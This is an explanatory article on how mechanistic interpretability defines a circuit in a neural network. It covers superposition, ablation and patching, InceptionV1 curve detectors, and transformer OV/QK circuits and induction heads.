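# What counts as a circuit in a neural network

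## Networks as graphs

A circuit is a part of a neural network's computation that someone has singled out as doing a particular job, such as detecting curves in an image or predicting which of two people a sentence will name next. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. People choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and those numbers come with no explanation. Nearly everyone in the field would agree that a circuit is a subgraph, meaning a selection of points and connecting lines from a larger diagram of the network. They disagree about what the points and lines are, which is easy to miss because they use the same word.

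### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a function that takes in several numbers and outputs one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* defines as the maximum of its input and zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give a total of 4, so the output is 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give a total of −2, so the output is 0.

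A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input. Because of the ReLU, an input's effect on a neuron depends on more than its weight. When the example neuron's total is −2, the ReLU outputs zero, and a small change in either input doesn't change that. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer, since a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

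A neural network can be represented as a computational graph, which has a node for each thing that computes a value and a directed edge wherever one node's value feeds into another. The obvious graph for a simple layered network has neurons as nodes and weights on the edges, but it is less obvious how to draw one for the networks behind language models.

### Inside a transformer

Those networks are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of it that much later circuit work adopted. They call the vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that stands for that token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in. At any depth the stream is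 therefore a running sum:

stream after layer *n* = embedding + outputs of all attention heads and MLPs in layers 1 to *n*

At the end, a last matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector at each position it can look back to. It converts the comparisons into proportions that add up to one, then mixes another set of vectors, the values, in those proportions. A matrix maps the mixture back into the residual stream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add, so an analyst can treat each head as a separate unit even though the software usually computes them together.

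A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get the inputs of a large set of neurons, applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix before adding it to the stream. There is also a normalisation step, which most accounts fold into the neighbouring matrices, although this is exact only up to a scaling factor that varies with the input.

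The residual stream is a sum, so what a head in layer 2 adds is still there when layer 9 reads the stream, unless a component in between cancels it. An edge in a transformer's graph can therefore run from any component to any later one. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying the matrices along such a path gives a "virtual weight" between two distant layers.

The running program does not store such edges separately; it stores only the running total. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a graph must be faithful to the model's computation, but that more than one graph can meet this requirement. Whether an influence counts as "direct" therefore depends partly on how the graph is drawn. If a head affects the output through a later MLP, its influence is indirect when the graph has a node for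 that MLP and direct when it does not.

### Choosing the grain

The analyst also decides how finely to divide the network. Conmy and colleagues list this as a step in the usual workflow, completed before the search for a circuit begins. A coarse graph has one node per attention head and one per MLP layer. A finer graph might split each head into its query, key and value, give every neuron its own node, or repeat all the nodes at each token position.

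The size of the graph depends heavily on what counts as a node. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) report between 234 and 1,188 nodes per language model when they count attention heads and whole MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 for the same models when they count individual MLP neurons.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey the advantages and drawbacks of each unit in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. A network has few layers, so even slow methods can test them all, but knowing that a layer matters reveals little about how it works. Attention heads are still few enough to enumerate, but their outputs are vectors, and a single head usually has several roles. Neurons are finer units and each outputs a single number, so they would be the natural place to stop subdividing if each had a single meaning.

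### Features, directions and superposition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, in which case it is called polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the circuits programme, describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found that the images that excite it most contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items, rather than some subtle feature that these share. Polysemantic neurons are awkward nodes for a graph. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered individually.

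So the essay took the feature as the basic unit instead. A feature is a scalar property that the network computes from its input, such as how strongly a curve of a certain orientation is present at a certain place. Olah and colleagues claimed that features correspond to directions in a layer. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, computed by multiplying each neuron's activation by a chosen coefficient and adding the results. If one neuron has a coefficient of 1 and all the others have 0, the direction is that neuron, so a graph of neurons is a special case of a graph of directions.

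It is hard to say what qualifies as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since an arbitrary blend of cat and car would count. "Any property a human can understand" is too narrow, because a network that predicts protein structure may have found something chemists have no name for yet. They tentatively settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and conceded that this is slightly circular. According to a reply to *What is a circuit?*, a question on an online forum, early papers also used "feature" both for the property of the input and for whatever represents it inside the network. Researchers now tend to call the internal representation a "latent".

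The leading explanation for why a network mixes its features is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. InceptionV1 appears to contain an example. A neuron in one of its middle layers detects cars fairly cleanly, with wheels at the bottom and windows on top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

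Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network small enough to draw. They trained it to store five features of varying importance in only two dimensions, with a ReLU to filter the output. When most features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

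Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each of its neighbours. On the two directions farther away it produces about −0.81, which a ReLU would set to zero. The false signal on the neighbours is called interference. It is tolerable when features are rarely active at the same time, and much weaker in high-dimensional spaces, where the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

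It is less certain how much of this carries over to large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and cites work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. The residual stream does at least create pressure towards superposition. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

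If the residual stream is rotated and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is adjusted to match, the model behaves exactly as before. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and it is probably a mistake to ask what "neuron 12 of the residual stream" means. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which gives training some tendency to align features with individual neurons.

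Researchers who want to use directions as nodes have to find them first. Mueller and colleagues stress that a direction's coefficients are not part of the original network. Because there are infinitely many possible directions, researchers generally train an extra model to propose some, and that model's errors can introduce errors into the circuit.

### Ablation and patching

Whatever the nodes are, the standard way to test whether one matters is to change its activation and see how the output changes. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the same node's activation on a different input.

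Suppose the model reads a sentence in which Tom and Anna meet and Tom hands over a book, and it correctly predicts "Anna" as the recipient. A researcher runs the model on that sentence and on a version with other names, then repeats the first run with one attention head's activation replaced by its activation from the second. If the prediction shifts, it depended on something in that head's original activation.

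### Two definitions and four choices

The forum question *What is a circuit?* distinguishes two meanings of the term, a set of components that ablation shows to be responsible for some task and a sequence of operations on features. Both ideas appear in published definitions. Olah and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as "a set of features, and the weighted edges that go between them". Barez and colleagues (2026) define it as a subgraph whose nodes are either components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, or features, and whose edges are "directed connections representing information flow or transformation between nodes".

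These definitions sound alike but differ in what they count as a circuit. A circuit in the 2020 sense is a claim about the network's parameters, which a sceptic can check by reading the weights. The 2026 wording also covers a list of attention heads that matter when the model processes a certain kind of sentence, which a sceptic would check by running the model. Two researchers can therefore name different parts as "the circuit" for the same behaviour and both be right about what they measured.

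Definitions of a circuit differ in what the nodes and edges are, how many inputs the circuit covers, and what rule picks the subgraph.

The choice of nodes can reverse a finding. For each of six tasks, Li and Subramani marked the top-scoring 10% of nodes on each of 1,000 examples. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes marked on at least half of the examples. This circuit contained a median of 88.6% of the nodes marked on a single example when the nodes were heads and MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were neurons.

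Ablating a task's own coarse circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. This suggests that the coarse "circuit for addition" consists mostly of components that the other tasks also use. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next.

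Whether a connection can be present but idle depends on the definition of an edge. A large weight between two nodes is present on every input, even when the earlier node's activation is zero and nothing passes along the connection. But an edge that represents information flow exists only if information flows between the nodes, which depends on the inputs the researcher has in mind.

Circuits also differ in how many inputs they are meant to cover. Barez and colleagues distinguish studying a capability, which a researcher specifies with a dataset of prompts that exercise it, from studying the model's decision on a single prompt. Circuits that researchers read off the weights are meant to apply more widely, since the weights are the same for every input.

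The last choice is the rule for picking the subgraph. Olah and colleagues describe the features as "tightly linked" but give no numerical cut-off. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), it is now more common to score every edge and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target for faithfulness, generally 80% or more. Faithfulness is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour.

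The circuit found depends heavily on the scoring method. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same tasks with two standard methods, and the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Circuits for two different tasks, both found with one of those methods, overlapped by 0.56. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

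In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task. They state that the circuit found will vary with how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures faithfulness. They also observe that papers on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of predicting, for example, that Anna gets the book, still refer to "the IOI circuit" as though there were only one.

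## Features joined by weights

Olah and colleagues presented their 2020 definition of a circuit as one of three speculative claims about neural networks. The others were that features are the basic units of a network and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim, such as finding curve detectors in four different image classifiers, but they thought research on circuits could continue even if that claim was false. Making the claim about circuits precise required a measure of how strongly two features are connected, and the glossary at the end of their essay gives a formula for it.

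### The weight between two directions

In the glossary, the nodes of a circuit are neurons or directions, and an edge joins any two nodes in adjacent layers. If both nodes are neurons, the weight of the edge is the one the network already stores for that pair. If they are directions, the weight is

n₁ W n₂ᵀ

where W is the matrix of weights between the layers, n₁ is the list of coefficients that defines the earlier direction, and n₂ᵀ is the list for the later direction, written as a column.

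For example, take two layers of two neurons each, with

W = [[0.6, −0.2], [0.4, 0.8]]

Each row of the weight matrix holds the outgoing weights of one earlier neuron, and each column holds the incoming weights of one later neuron. Let the earlier direction be n₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The weight from this direction into the first later neuron is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68. The weight into the second is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.52. If the later node is also a direction, say (0.8, −0.6), the edge between the two directions has weight 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.6 × 0.52, or about 0.23.

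The choice of nodes can change the sign of an edge. In the example, the first neuron in the earlier layer inhibits the second neuron in the later layer, with a weight of −0.2. But the direction, which includes that earlier neuron, excites the same later neuron, with a weight of 0.52.

These weights describe how much a node changes a later neuron's total before the ReLU. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Curve Detectors* that this total is a linear function of the previous layer's activations, so the arithmetic is exact up to that point. If the direction n₁ is active at strength 2, it adds 1.04 to the second neuron's total. If that neuron has a bias of −3 and no other input, it still outputs zero, even though the edge has a weight of 0.52. When the later node is a combination of neurons, the ReLU acts on each neuron before they are combined, so the 0.23 above is exact only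 while both neurons are above zero.

The formula doesn't refer to an input, a dataset or a behaviour. It also puts an edge between every pair of nodes in adjacent layers, so an enormous number of subgraphs would qualify as circuits, and most would be of no interest. The essay's examples better show which subgraphs its authors cared about.

### Curves and dog heads

A well-studied example is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves in a particular orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. Together, the ten cover all orientations.

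Interpreting the weights into these neurons requires knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to, so the group worked hard to establish that these really are curve detectors. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. The images that activated it most were reliably curves in the expected orientation. Drawings of curves could push its activation up to 24 standard deviations above average. The evidence is less clear for weak activations, which are far more common. When the group weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images.

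InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning it applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the image. An edge between two of its neurons is therefore a grid with one weight for each relative position. For the curve detectors, the grid is 5 × 5, so an edge consists of 25 weights.

The main inputs to a mixed3b curve detector are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from the layer before. Olah and colleagues plotted the grid of weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same preferred orientation. The large positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. So the later neuron becomes more active when the early detector detects a small piece of curve at each point along a larger arc. If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, and a curve bending the wrong way suppresses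 the later neuron. If the orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where they match better.

The same pattern recurs in all ten curve detectors, rotated to match each neuron's orientation. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. The repetition makes the explanation much shorter, because someone who understands one detector more or less understands them all.

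The essay's second example spans four layers. InceptionV1 has to distinguish around a hundred dog breeds, and it has many neurons for parts of dogs. Some of these form two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, then both excite neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The grids of weights also reflect where parts should be. For instance, a neuron for a head with a neck is excited by a head only on the side where the head should be.

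The network could have relied on detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced something more elaborate. They add in a note that more direct routes also run from the parts of a head to the final detectors, bypassing both pathways. So even this circuit, as they describe it, includes only some of the connections involved in the detection.

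### Reading, editing and rebuilding

Researchers can easily see a pattern in a grid of numbers and invent an explanation for it. Olah and colleagues thought the study of circuits was less prone to this error than most interpretability research, because a claim about a small set of weights is falsifiable. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

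The first check was whether the explanation fitted the curve detector's inputs and outputs. The inputs should add up to a method of detecting curves, and the neurons it feeds into should be ones that could use a curve. The essay reports that both hold. The later neurons include detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and their weights from the curve detectors are as expected. This is decent evidence, but the fit was judged by the same people who proposed the explanation.

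Editing the network is a harder test. In a set of conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reports that dropping the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as expected from the mirrored pathways. The slides give no error rates, so it is hard to say how specific the damage was. Removing a neuron's connections has the same effect as setting its output to zero, so the edit amounts to ablating a neuron. Olah therefore tested a claim about weights by changing the network and running it.

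In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the curve detector circuit from scratch. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network based on their understanding of the algorithm, without copying the trained values. The rebuilt circuit had hundreds of neurons over five layers. It combines simple edge filters into detectors for lines and small curves, then combines those into the final curve detectors. When the researchers tested both sets of curve detectors on drawn curves, the handmade neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

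The rebuilt circuit has around 50,000 parameters, too many to have been set correctly by luck. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves in roughly the way InceptionV1 does. But it doesn't show that InceptionV1 does nothing else. The handmade detectors are less robust than the originals to changes in colour and texture, which suggests that InceptionV1 may do something more. The extra robustness presumably comes from weights that the explanation left out.

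### Early strains on the definition

Many weights were left out. The essay's account of the curve detectors mentions many smaller weights whose role its authors did not understand. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains that the group usually looked at a neuron's largest weights, stopped when it became impractical to continue, and did not know how much the small ones mattered. They could matter a lot. If a neuron has ten inputs with weights of 0.5 and a thousand with weights of 0.01, and all of them are equally active, the small weights contribute twice as much to its total as the large ones.

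An alternative is to compress a neuron's weights into a few components and study those, which sometimes works for a whole family of neurons at once. But the components may themselves mix unrelated things, and they no longer correspond to the neurons on which the ReLU acts. Voss and colleagues also hoped that training networks to have few connections might remove the problem, and other researchers have since pursued this idea.

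The curve circuit also doesn't strictly follow the rule about adjacent layers. Its 5 × 5 grids aren't stored as weights anywhere in InceptionV1. Between the two layers of curve detectors, the network first uses 1 × 1 grids to squeeze the earlier layer's output into far fewer channels, then applies a ReLU, and then applies 5 × 5 grids to the result. The squeezed channels tend to be polysemantic because so much information has to fit into them. So the group ignored the ReLU, multiplied the two sets of weights together, and treated the product as a single edge.

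Voss and colleagues call such products expanded weights. They can be badly wrong. Suppose a network has ReLUs and no biases. An input x feeds two neurons, with a weight of 1 into the first and −1 into the second, and both feed an output neuron with a weight of 1. The expanded weight from x to the output is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, as if x had no influence. But the first neuron passes on x when x is positive, and the second passes on −x when x is negative, so the output is the absolute value of x.

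Something very similar happens in InceptionV1. Some of its neurons detect the boundaries of objects, partly by responding to a change between fine detail and blur. They respond to the change in either direction because their inputs include detectors for both. Fine detail two layers back matters a great deal to a boundary detector, but the expanded weights don't show this. Fine detail at a given spot excites one kind of input and inhibits the other, so the weights cancel. Voss and colleagues suggest using the gradient on a particular image instead, or the largest gradient that any image can produce. Either would fix the problem, but both replace the weight with a gradient, and the first gives an edge whose strength changes with the image.

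Superposition makes it a problem to use neurons as the nodes of a circuit. InceptionV1 spreads a car feature over several dog neurons. On a graph of neurons, this looks like a car detector exciting several dog detectors, which misdescribes what the network is doing. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that training mixes features because mixing them is useful. The network had already separated out the car feature, so it had not failed to tell cars from dogs.

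In principle, the 2020 definition covers such cases, because its nodes can be directions. If someone knew the ten directions for two neurons with five meanings each, n₁ W n₂ᵀ would give a separate weight for each of the 25 connections between those meanings. But nobody had a reliable way of finding the directions in 2020. The essay expressed hope that researchers might "unfold" a network into one with pure features, or train networks without polysemantic neurons. In practice, the group mostly used individual neurons as nodes. According to Olah, they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers.

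### Edges that skip layers

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, tried to do for language models what the earlier work had done for InceptionV1. They started with very small transformers, which had at most two layers and contained attention heads but no MLPs. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers, each with both attention heads and an MLP.

Every layer of a transformer can read what any earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, so edges cannot be restricted to adjacent layers, and they are weighted by virtual weights instead of stored ones. If one layer writes to the stream with a matrix W_O and a later layer reads from it with a matrix W_I, the virtual weights between them are the entries of the product W_I W_O.

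In a stream with three dimensions, a neuron in layer 1 might add (1, 2, 0) for each unit of its activation, and a neuron in layer 9 might read the stream with coefficients (0.5, 0.25, 3). The virtual weight between them is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 0 × 3 = 1. For another layer 9 neuron with coefficients (2, −1, 3), the virtual weight is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the layer 1 neuron has no direct effect on it, however active it becomes. Components can therefore share one stream without all interfering with one another. An attention head typically writes to only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that can have thousands, so two heads can easily use separate dimensions.

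Like the edges in InceptionV1, virtual weights are fixed once training ends, if one ignores the normalisation step. They are harder to interpret because a virtual weight measures only the direct route between two components. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the residual stream by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. In that case, a neuron in layer 1 could have a large virtual weight to a neuron in layer 9 but almost no effect on it, because the route through the clearing component cancels the direct one. Many virtual weights between learned features are also by-products of superposition, a problem called interference.

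### OV and QK circuits

Attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues' main contribution was to show that much of what a head does can still be determined from fixed matrices.

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. A head at position i scores each position j that it can look back to, using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

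With A_ij for the proportions it derives from these scores, W_V for the value matrix and W_O for the output matrix, the head adds this to the stream:

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The four matrices appear only in two pairs. The product W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V determines what it passes on from there. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The software keeps the matrices separate because that takes much less compute, but only the products matter for understanding the head.

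They also extended both products to tokens. The matrix W_E turns tokens into embeddings, and W_U turns the final stream into scores. In a one-layer model, the full OV circuit of a head is W_U W_O W_V W_E. Its entry for each pair of tokens gives how much attending to the first token raises the score of the second as a prediction. The full QK circuit is W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, and its entry for each pair gives the attention score when one token is at the current position and the other is earlier.

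Every attention head has a QK circuit and an OV circuit, whatever the head does, and each is a product of matrices. This use of "circuit" differs from the one in 2020, when the word meant a subgraph that someone had picked out because its features were closely linked. The OV circuit is still fairly close to the older idea, since one can treat tokens as nodes and each entry as the weight of an edge between an input token and an output token. The QK circuit fits less well, because its entries are scores for pairs of tokens rather than connections from an earlier node to a later one.

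The edges in the OV circuit aren't quite constant either. The matrix is the same for every input, but its effect depends on how much attention the head puts on each token, which varies. If the entry linking a source token to a predicted token is 3, the head raises the predicted token's score by 2.7 when it puts 90% of its attention on the source token, and by 0.03 when it puts 1% there. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model, one to record the attention patterns and a second with those patterns held fixed. The model's output in the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so it can be split exactly into contributions. The drawback is that the explanation takes the attention patterns as given.

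### Expanding the paths

When the attention patterns are fixed, a transformer without MLPs is a product of matrices. Elhage and colleagues expand this product into a sum in which each term is a path from the input tokens to the output. A one-layer model has one path for each head and a direct path that goes from the embedding to the output without passing through a head. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 169 paths: 1 direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer.

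The direct path can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A path through one head involves three tokens: the current one, an earlier one that the head attends to, and the predicted one. Elhage and colleagues call these three-token patterns skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", for example, the head attends from "in" to "keep" and raises the score of "mind".

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a model's weight matrices to show a mistake that the model was bound to make. A head that handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" has to look back at "keep" from both "in" and "at". What it passes on depends only on "keep", so it raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" in both places. This also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This seems to me among the best arguments for reading weights, because it lets researchers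 find an error and its cause without testing the inputs that trigger it.

Reading the weights has limits even in a one-layer model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a huge database, in that how it works is no longer mysterious but no one can hold it all in their head. A small entry can also mislead, since a head's weight for a pair of tokens may be zero only because another head already does that job.

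Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise this large matrix. A positive eigenvalue of the full OV circuit means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores, which is roughly what copying is. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying. However, positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. The matrix [[4, 3], [−2, −1]] has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its last entry is −1, so a head with that OV circuit would make the second token less likely after attending to it. They acknowledge such cases, and found that other measures of copying supported the same conclusion.

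### Induction heads

The most influential circuit in the 2021 work needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" appears again later. A model that can use its context should predict "urs" next.

In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream. At "urs", it adds the information that the previous token was "D". In layer 2, an induction head at the second "D" has a query that matches positions whose previous token was "D", so it attends to "urs". Its OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the score of "urs". The same two steps work for any repeated sequence, including one that never appeared in training.

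The edge between the two heads runs into the keys of the second, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries (Q-composition) or its values (V-composition). They measured the strength of K-composition as

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. From this they subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The result is a weight edge between whole components, since it depends only on parameters, but it compresses an entire matrix into one number. It shows that the second head can read what the first one writes, and leaves open what passes between them.

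The researchers checked the account in two ways. First, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary knowledge of language was useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Second, they calculated the eigenvalues of the matrices involved. If the account is right, the OV circuits should copy and the QK circuits should match a token with an earlier copy of itself, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of all the induction heads. The researchers had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition, but that didn't make the test circular, because a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues.

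The 144 paths through two heads are examples of V-composition. Each acts as a "virtual attention head" that moves information twice, and could in principle do something like attending to the subject of the previous clause. Each path looked weak on its own, but the 144 together might still matter. No single activation corresponds to one of these paths, so Elhage and colleagues couldn't remove a path by setting an activation to zero. They ran the model with its attention patterns fixed and the heads' outputs removed, saving what each head would have written, then ran it again with the saved outputs put back in. The second run included the direct path and the single-head paths but no V-composition, and its loss was only slightly worse than the full model's. They therefore needed an intervention to justify leaving these paths out of an account based on weights.

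The list of edges later turned out to be incomplete because, according to a correction to the paper, a bug had affected the composition scores. To save time, the code reordered the matrices in a product, which preserves the eigenvalues but can change the norm. The wrong formula was very sensitive to the connection between an induction head and a previous-token head, and filtered out most others. In the corrected diagram, that connection is as strong as before, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head circuit is the minimal version of an induction head.

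### MLP layers and the return to features

Elhage and colleagues reported that large models also form many induction heads, which use the same K-composition with a previous-token head. But MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the 2021 methods made little progress in explaining them. Since many heads exchange information with MLPs, one can understand less than the remaining third of a model from attention alone.

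The mathematics only partly explains the lack of progress on MLPs. In a one-layer model, once the attention patterns are fixed, the same expansion gives each token's exact effect on the input to each MLP neuron, either directly or through a given head. The neurons' effects on the output scores are also linear. The nonlinearity in between prevents the weights from being multiplied straight through. InceptionV1 had the same obstacle, and the group got around it by working out what each neuron meant, but they mostly couldn't do this in language models. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The group had suspected that superposition was the cause, and in a comment added in 2023, Olah called the lack of progress on MLPs the paper's biggest weakness.

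In a short, informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah revisits the framework. He explains that the 2021 paper relied on eigenvalues because its authors had no way to extract features from superposition. They used token embeddings as a stand-in for simple features near the start of a model, and the output matrix for the matching features near the end. This works best in small models.

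Features let him describe the heads more directly. Let X be a feature of the current token, prev(X) a feature indicating that X was present one token earlier, and say(X) a feature that makes the model produce X. A copying head's OV circuit connects X to say(X), and a previous-token head's connects X to prev(X). An induction head's OV circuit also connects X to say(X), while its QK circuit pairs X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one. If the features are listed in matching order, each of these matrices should be roughly diagonal, with large positive entries for the connected pairs, which is why positive eigenvalues were a reasonable sign to look for.

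With this change, the OV circuit fits the 2020 definition again, with features as nodes and a weight between each pair. The QK circuit still takes two features to produce one score, and the score affects the output only by changing what the head attends to. To address the QK circuit, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's attention pattern through interactions between pairs of features and add the results to graphs that trace how features influence one another on a single prompt.

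## Edges tested by intervention

Elhage and colleagues started from the weights and worked out what a model could do with them. From 2022, many researchers instead started from something a model does reliably, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence, and searched for the parts that produce it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, defined a circuit as a subgraph of the model "responsible for some behavior". They noted that this was coarser than the 2020 definition, since the nodes are components of the model instead of features.

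The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects two components when one takes the other's output as input. Because later components can receive output from all the earlier ones, OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges. An edge only shows that one component can affect another, so researchers have to find the few edges that the behaviour depends on.

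Researchers specify the behaviour with a set of prompts and a measure of success. Changing the prompts may change the circuit. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) treat the dataset as part of the behaviour's definition, and warn that an explanation accurate on one dataset generally doesn't transfer to another.

### Running part of a network

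A few heads taken out of a transformer don't make a working network, because they still read inputs from everything around them. To find out what a circuit does alone, researchers run the whole network but fix every component outside the circuit at some substitute value. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the resulting function as

f_C(x | C̄ = α)

where x is the input, C is the circuit, C̄ is the rest of the network and α is the list of substitute values. The function depends on α as well as on C, so two people can agree on the subgraph and still disagree about what it computes.

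The usual substitutes for a component's value are zero, its average over many prompts, and its value on one other prompt (a resampled value). Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes ReLU(s + h − 10), where s is the signal of interest and h comes from a head outside the circuit that always outputs something between 9 and 11. When s is 2, the neuron normally outputs between 1 and 3. Setting h to zero makes the neuron output ReLU(−8) = 0, so the circuit seems not to work without that head. Setting h to its average of 10 gives an output of 2, and a resampled value gives something between 1 and 3. The head only served as a constant input to the neuron, which zeroing removed. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why zeroing gave them noisy results.

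The average activation may be a state the network never enters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so that their average is the empty centre. The choice of prompts to average over also matters. In the sentences Wang and colleagues studied, one name always occurs twice, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that some name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, using the same sentence template to preserve the grammatical information.

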